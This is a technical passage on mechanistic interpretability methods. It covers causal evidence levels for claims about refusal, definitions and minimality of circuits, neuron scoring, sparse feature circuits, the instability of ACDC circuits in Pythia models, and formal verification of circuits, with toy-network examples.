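Joshi and colleagues match claims to evidence using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. The lowest level covers associations, such as whether an activation tends to be high when a model refuses a request. The second covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused it had the activation been different.

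For refusals, this gives the following:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | The layer contains information about refusal | The model uses this information to refuse |
| Deleting a component reduces refusals | Refusal depends on the component on the tested prompts, given this kind of deletion | The component is the only mechanism for refusal |
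| Patching a component produces refusals | The patch is enough to change the output on the tested prompts | The model needs the component in order to refuse |
| Steering along a direction produces refusals | The direction can control refusal | The model represents refusal along this direction |

The claims in the last column require different kinds of additional evidence. To show that a direction represents refusal, researchers could test whether intervening on it changes refusal without changing other concepts, whether the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt, and whether the intervention combines with others as the proposed algorithm predicts. To show that a mechanism is unique, they would have to rule out the alternatives, which more interventions on the same component cannot do. The direction (1, 1, 0) passes both a patching test and a deletion test, so neither test settles whether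 a direction represents a property.

Patching can answer a counterfactual question about a single activation. A researcher reruns the network on the same input, with any random choices fixed, and changes that activation. The result is exactly what the network would have output. The view that patching does not answer counterfactual questions, because they require a model of everything that stays fixed when the activation changes, is therefore too strict here. That requirement is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice. Questions about a concept are harder, such as what the model would have said if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer them, the researcher must know which activations correspond to recognising harm, and that is the disputed part of the definition of a feature.

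Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could imply a higher level than the method reached, and 12.4% were two levels too high. Common examples were "encodes" for what a probe can predict and "the circuit" for one of possibly several. The figures are approximate because language models made the judgments, with only moderate agreement between them, and the researchers classified "may encode" in the same way as "encodes". When they reclassified 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the 53.5% fell to 47%.

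## Circuits as the part of a network that a feature influences

Walker and colleagues define a circuit as the influence that a feature has on the network, which they describe in an appendix as the responses of the network's components to the feature. They start with a feature and trace its effects forward. Researchers who look for circuits usually start with something a model does, such as choosing "are" over "is", and work backward to the parts of the network that produce it. Working backward finds only the parts needed to produce the chosen behaviour, whereas a circuit in Walker and colleagues' sense includes every effect of the feature, even on outputs that nobody was studying.

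The forward definition suits a researcher who wants to find everything that a refusal direction affects, but it does not yet specify a sub-graph. A feature's influence is the difference between what happens with and without it, so the researcher has to choose a pair of inputs to compare. They also need a rule for which nodes and edges count as responding, and a threshold for how large a response must be. In a transformer, the threshold cannot be zero, because every component reads from the same running total and a change to one feature usually has some small effect on everything after it.

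### One feature's circuit in a small network

Suppose the next layer of the network that sorts eggs and cubes has three neurons and two outputs:

a = ReLU(r + c − 1)

b = ReLU(r)

d = ReLU(c + 0.1r)

y₁ = a, y₂ = b + d

As before, r is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and c is +1 for cubes and −1 for eggs. The output y₁ detects red cubes, and y₂ could be a price that is higher for red objects and for cubes.

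To find the circuit for colour, we compare two objects that differ only in colour. A node belongs to the circuit if its value differs between them by more than 0.5. An edge belongs if changing only the value it carries changes the value of the node at its end by more than 0.5.

| | Blue cube | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
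| y₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 |

For cubes, the circuit has two paths, from r through a to y₁ and from r through b to y₂. For eggs, only the path through b remains, because a is off for both colours. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds d to the circuit for cubes but not to the one for eggs. These circuits are all correct, but a claim about "the colour circuit" is incomplete unless it states the comparison and the threshold.

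The edge rule and the node rule can also disagree. If the network had another neuron e = ReLU(r) and an output y₃ = b − e, changing the value along only one of the edges into y₃ would change y₃. But b and e are always equal, so y₃ is always zero. Colour therefore influences y₃ by the edge rule but not by the node rule.

Working backward from y₁ gives a different sub-graph. To reproduce y₁ on all four objects, we need r, c and a. This circuit includes c, which does not depend on colour, and leaves out b and y₂, which do. If we test only cubes, c is always 1 and we can replace it with a constant, so the circuit shrinks to the path from r through a to y₁, which is also part of the forward circuit.

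### What "smallest" means

Researchers who work backward usually want the smallest sub-graph that reproduces the behaviour, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four of them using a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂ because the equal pairs cancel.

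| Circuit | What happens when we remove components | Name |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₅ | Removing v₁ breaks it | Quasi-minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single one breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not | Locally minimal |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any one or more breaks it | Subset-minimal |
| v₁ | No working circuit has fewer components | Cardinally minimal |

The last two circuits both reproduce the output perfectly and have no component in common.

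Trying every sub-graph to find the smallest circuit is infeasible in all but tiny networks. Most algorithms instead go through the components, or the edges between them, and delete each one whose removal does little harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR network does not meet this condition because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not.

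Blocking sets help show how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. A blocking set is a group of components of which every working circuit must contain at least one. No working circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest collection that includes a member of each blocking set. In experiments with blocking sets of up to three components, some circuits found by deletion were exactly this size, so nothing smaller would have worked.

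### Scoring neurons by their centroids

Walker and colleagues' own method for finding circuits gives each neuron a score. They alter the neuron, recompute the centroid at an input x, and divide the distance between the old and new centroids by the length of the old one. The score is the average over a set of N inputs:

s = (1/N) Σ ‖μ(x) − μ′(x)‖ / ‖μ(x)‖

Here μ(x) is the original centroid and μ′(x) is the centroid after the change. The formula does not specify the kind of change, although an appendix describes pruning neurons. The choice matters because adding a constant to a neuron in an MLP block changes the block's output but none of its derivatives, so the block's centroid stays the same and the score is zero.

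We can score each neuron in the first section's network, y = n₁ − n₂, by deleting it. Near (3, 1) the centroid is (0, 2). Deleting n₂ changes it to (1, 1) and deleting n₁ changes it to (−1, 1), so both neurons score 0.71. Near (1, 3) the centroid is (1, 1). Deleting n₂ has no effect because it is already off, while deleting n₁ changes the centroid to (0, 0), for a score of 1. The neurons tie on the first input, but averaged over both inputs, n₁ scores 0.85 and n₂ scores 0.35.

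The score measures how a neuron affects centroids, whereas the definition of a circuit concerns how a feature affects neurons. The feature only determines which inputs to average over. The result is also a ranking of neurons, with no edges between them.

Walker and colleagues tested the score on a neuron whose role was already known. In 2023, Clement and Joseph had given GPT-2 Large a prompt that ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", where the next word should be "an". They patched every neuron in a layer and found one, number 892 in the MLP block of layer 31, that was responsible for predicting "an". Walker and colleagues took the vector that enters this block at the last word, sampled 256 points within 0.25 of it, and used the block's centroids to score each neuron. Most neurons scored low, and number 892 was above the 99.8th percentile.

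The layer has 5,120 neurons, so about ten of them score in this range, and a researcher would still have to patch these to find the right one. The researchers also knew which layer to examine. If the same share of neurons scored in this range in each of the model's 36 layers, about 370 candidates would remain. Walker and colleagues checked that the scores vary little between samples and that a neuron's percentile is stable as the neighbourhood grows. These checks show that the ranking is repeatable, but not that it reflects how much each neuron affects "an".

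There is reason to doubt that the score reflects a neuron's effect on the next word. An MLP block in GPT-2 has a single layer of neurons, so we can calculate how deleting one changes the block's centroid. Ignoring the normalisation at the block's entrance, the centroid changes by the neuron's incoming weight vector, multiplied by the slope of its nonlinear function at that input and by the sum of its outgoing weights. At a given input, the score is therefore proportional to the product of the vector's length, the slope and the absolute value of the sum. None of these depends on which word the neuron promotes. A neuron with outgoing weights of 3 and −3 would score zero, although it might strongly affect the next word.

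The sum of the outgoing weights is a particularly poor choice in GPT-2, because the model normalises the running total before any later component uses it. The first step of the normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries. The block's centroid describes only that average, just as the centroid of a classifier's scores describes only the part that the softmax discards. Neuron 892 may score highly only because it has large weights and is in a steep part of its nonlinear function, which is likely for any influential neuron. One could test this by scoring the layer on prompts where the next word should be something else. If neuron 892 still ranked near the top, the score would not be specific to "an".

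### Latents as nodes

A circuit made of neurons or attention heads can be hard to interpret even when it is correct, because each neuron or head may respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead use the latents of sparse autoencoders as nodes. An autoencoder does not reconstruct an activation vector perfectly, so they write the vector as the sum of its active latents and an error term for what is missing. Because the sum is exact, they can treat the latents and error terms as steps in the model's computation without changing its output. Each latent and each error term is a separate node at each word position.

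To find how much each node matters, they then use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is how much this measure changes when they patch the node's value on the second input into the model's run on the first. Patching every node in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect by multiplying the difference in the node's value between the two inputs by the derivative of the measure with respect to the node. Running the model forward twice and backward once gives estimates for all the nodes.

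Because the estimate is a product, it is zero if the node's activation is the same for both inputs or if changing the node does not affect the measure. The method therefore combines the forward and backward definitions, and finds the nodes that lie between a property of the input and a behaviour. In the earlier example, if we compared a blue cube with a red one and measured y₁, the method would keep a but drop b, which does not affect y₁, and c, which is the same for both cubes.

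Like the Jacobian lens, the estimate can miss the effect of a neuron that switches on between the two values. If a neuron computes ReLU(n₁ − 1.2) and n₁ goes from 0.6 to 1.6, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.4, but the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate is usually accurate, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They use a better estimate that averages the derivative over ten evenly spaced points between the two values. In the example, n₁ exceeds 1.2 at four of the ten points, so the average derivative is 0.4 and the estimate is correct.

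They compute a similar estimate for each edge, average the estimates over many pairs of inputs, and keep the nodes and edges whose effects exceed two thresholds. This supplies everything the forward definition alone lacks, as well as a measure of the output.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. To judge a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained, on a scale from 0 (every node set to its average) to 1 (the full model). About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma, while explaining half of it with neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Deleting a few nodes from the circuits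 eliminated the behaviour, whereas with neurons it took hundreds or thousands.

The comparison favours latents partly because each error term is a whole vector, so one error node can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore also removed the error nodes. Removing those of the MLP and attention layers did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The latents therefore fail to capture some of what the model needs. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences used different words.

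Circuits small enough for people to read explain less of a model's behaviour. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girl", Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. These nodes seem to work in two ways. Some latents detect the grammatical number of the subject and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs it. Gemma also has latents that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. This explanation is plausible, but each circuit accounts for only 21% of the behaviour. A fuller explanation would need many more nodes, which may not work in the same ways.

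*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses pieces of the weights as nodes instead of pieces of the activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices and trains a small auxiliary network to predict which of these pieces the model needs on each input. Training favors splits in which few pieces are needed at a time and the rest can be weakened by random amounts without changing the output. In the two-neuron network, one piece could be the weights into n₁ and another the weights into n₂. We can delete the second piece without changing the output near (1, 3), but not near (3, 1). The circuit for an input is the set of pieces it needs. Since the pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, little should be left over for error terms to hold. The method was tested on small networks with known answers, so it is less established for language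 models than sparse autoencoders are.

### One behaviour, many circuits

Circuits found for the same behaviour on different sets of inputs may differ. Méloux and colleagues showed by enumeration that a tiny network can contain dozens of perfect circuits for one task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

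The researchers used a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, and the model should then produce the target. The rule doesn't depend on the particular words, so the researchers could vary them without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training data, matched word lengths across the bands, and added a control group drawn from all four.

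Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the connections between them. For each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the one from a corrupted input, which here had random words instead of the repeated five. It deletes the edge if this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a threshold. They ran ACDC three times for each group of words in each of five models, with new samples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

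In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, and in all five models, deleting the circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero. But in the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their combined edges on average, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words. Someone who compared only the edges might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

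Circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed almost as much, sharing 39% of their edges in the largest model. The researchers also checked whether the edges found in only one group of words were useful only for that group. They started with the edges common to all five groups, added the edges specific to one group, and measured how much accuracy rose on that group and on the others:

| Model size | Edges shared, same band | Edges shared, different bands | Accuracy gain, same group | Accuracy gain, other groups |
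|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 80% | 76% | 12 points | 10 points |
| 160M | 59% | 56% | 30 points | 28 points |
| 410M | 45% | 43% | 45 points | 43 points |
| 1B | 48% | 47% | 51 points | 49 points |
| 1.4B | 39% | 37% | 76 points | 73 points |

The edges specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words, and those specific to common words helped nearly as much with rare ones. About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of the three runs, so they mostly reflect which of several interchangeable edges the algorithm happened to keep. The edges that appeared for at least three of the five groups were enough to recover almost all of a circuit's accuracy in every model with more than 70M parameters.

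A second test replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state from a sentence in another band. The four larger models then output the other sentence's target at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than the transfer of edges between bands, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. In that case, the swap would carry over the answer regardless of how the model had computed it.

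These tests can detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. They kept six models in which separate deletions confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

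The evidence for a single mechanism has limits. The edges specific to a group gave a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on that group. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set deleted values to zero, but doing so also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference to show. The nodes are also coarse. One attention head could use different latents for rare and common words, and a circuit made of whole heads would look the same for both. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave the same general result, although circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

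Results like these also depend on which edges researchers keep when they test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, including edges that the algorithm deleted. In the egg-and-cube example, a circuit with the edge from r to a would also keep the edge from r to b. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all groups this way, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Researchers can therefore mistake an incomplete circuit for a nearly perfect one, or two circuits with different edges for the same circuit.

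The results suggest that the backward definition identifies a set of interchangeable sub-graphs rather than a single one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also advise against calling two circuits different mechanisms before testing each on the other's inputs.

### Proving a claim for every input in a region

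In all these experiments, researchers test a circuit on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's on every input in a continuous region. They fix the values of everything outside the circuit, for example at zero. The region contains all inputs within a small distance of some chosen examples, such as all pictures that differ slightly from one of a few photographs.

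In the network with y = n₁ − n₂, suppose a circuit contains n₁ but not n₂, and we set n₂ to zero. The circuit's error is then the value n₂ would have had. If the region contains every input within 1 of (1, 3) in each coordinate, x₁ is at most 2 and x₂ is at least 2, so n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is always 0 and the circuit is exact. If we widen the region to 1.5, x₁ can reach 2.5 while x₂ falls to 1.5, so the error can be as large as 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the circuit is not valid on the wider region.

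The error exceeds 0.5 only in one corner, which takes up about 1.4% of the wider region, so a researcher who tested 50 random points would miss the corner about half the time and accept the circuit. Around (3, 1), the same circuit fails immediately because it gives 4 where the network gives 2.

Hadad and colleagues prove such claims with tools built to check neural networks for safety. These tools normally examine one network at a time, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network that takes one input and produces both sets of outputs. They then use the tool to try to prove that no input in the region makes the outputs differ by more than δ. Checking a ReLU network's linear regions one by one would be exact, but there are usually too many of them, so practical tools compute bounds on the outputs that hold across the whole set of inputs. If the bounds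 are too loose, the tool can fail to confirm a valid circuit.

To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and deleted one component at a time, restoring it unless the tool confirmed that the circuit was still valid. They compared this with the same procedure when validity was checked on sampled inputs instead of by proof. The networks were image classifiers and similar vision models from the standard benchmarks for verification tools. The components were neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters for the other three datasets.

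| Dataset | Circuit size, sampling | Valid across the region, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The procedure guarantees that every circuit found with proofs is valid across its region, because it never accepts an unproved deletion. Most of the sampled circuits were not valid, but one to three extra components were usually enough to fix this. Finding circuits with proofs took longer than sampling, which took less than half a second per circuit.

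The same approach addresses the choice of values for the parts outside the circuit. Setting them to zero or to their averages is arbitrary, and a circuit may work only for that choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also require the circuit to give nearly the right output on each example for every set of values that some input in the region could produce in the other parts. Circuits found with zeros met this requirement between 38% and 58% of the time, and those found with averages between 33% and 63%. Circuits found with proofs again met it every time and were of similar size. The requirement can be stricter than is needed to match the network's real behaviour, because the circuit's values come from one input and the other parts' values from another, and the two may never occur together. Such unnatural combinations can activate a dormant pathway, but here they could only cause the test to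 reject a circuit, since a circuit has to pass for every combination.

The main obstacle is scale. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and their circuits have at most around 66 components. Nobody could currently use this method to prove anything comparable about the copying circuits in Pythia.

The proofs bring back the input region as the set of inputs on which a claim about a circuit holds. On all of these inputs, the same sub-graph reproduces the network's output to within δ. This set can cross many linear regions, because neurons may switch on and off as long as the error stays within δ. But it need not correspond to a feature. A verification tool needs the set written as constraints on the input numbers, which is easy for "every pixel within 0.01 of its value in this photograph", but nobody knows how to do it for "every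 picture with whiskers". For now, researchers can prove that a circuit is valid for small changes to particular pictures of cats, but they can only use samples to support the claim that it is the circuit for whiskers.
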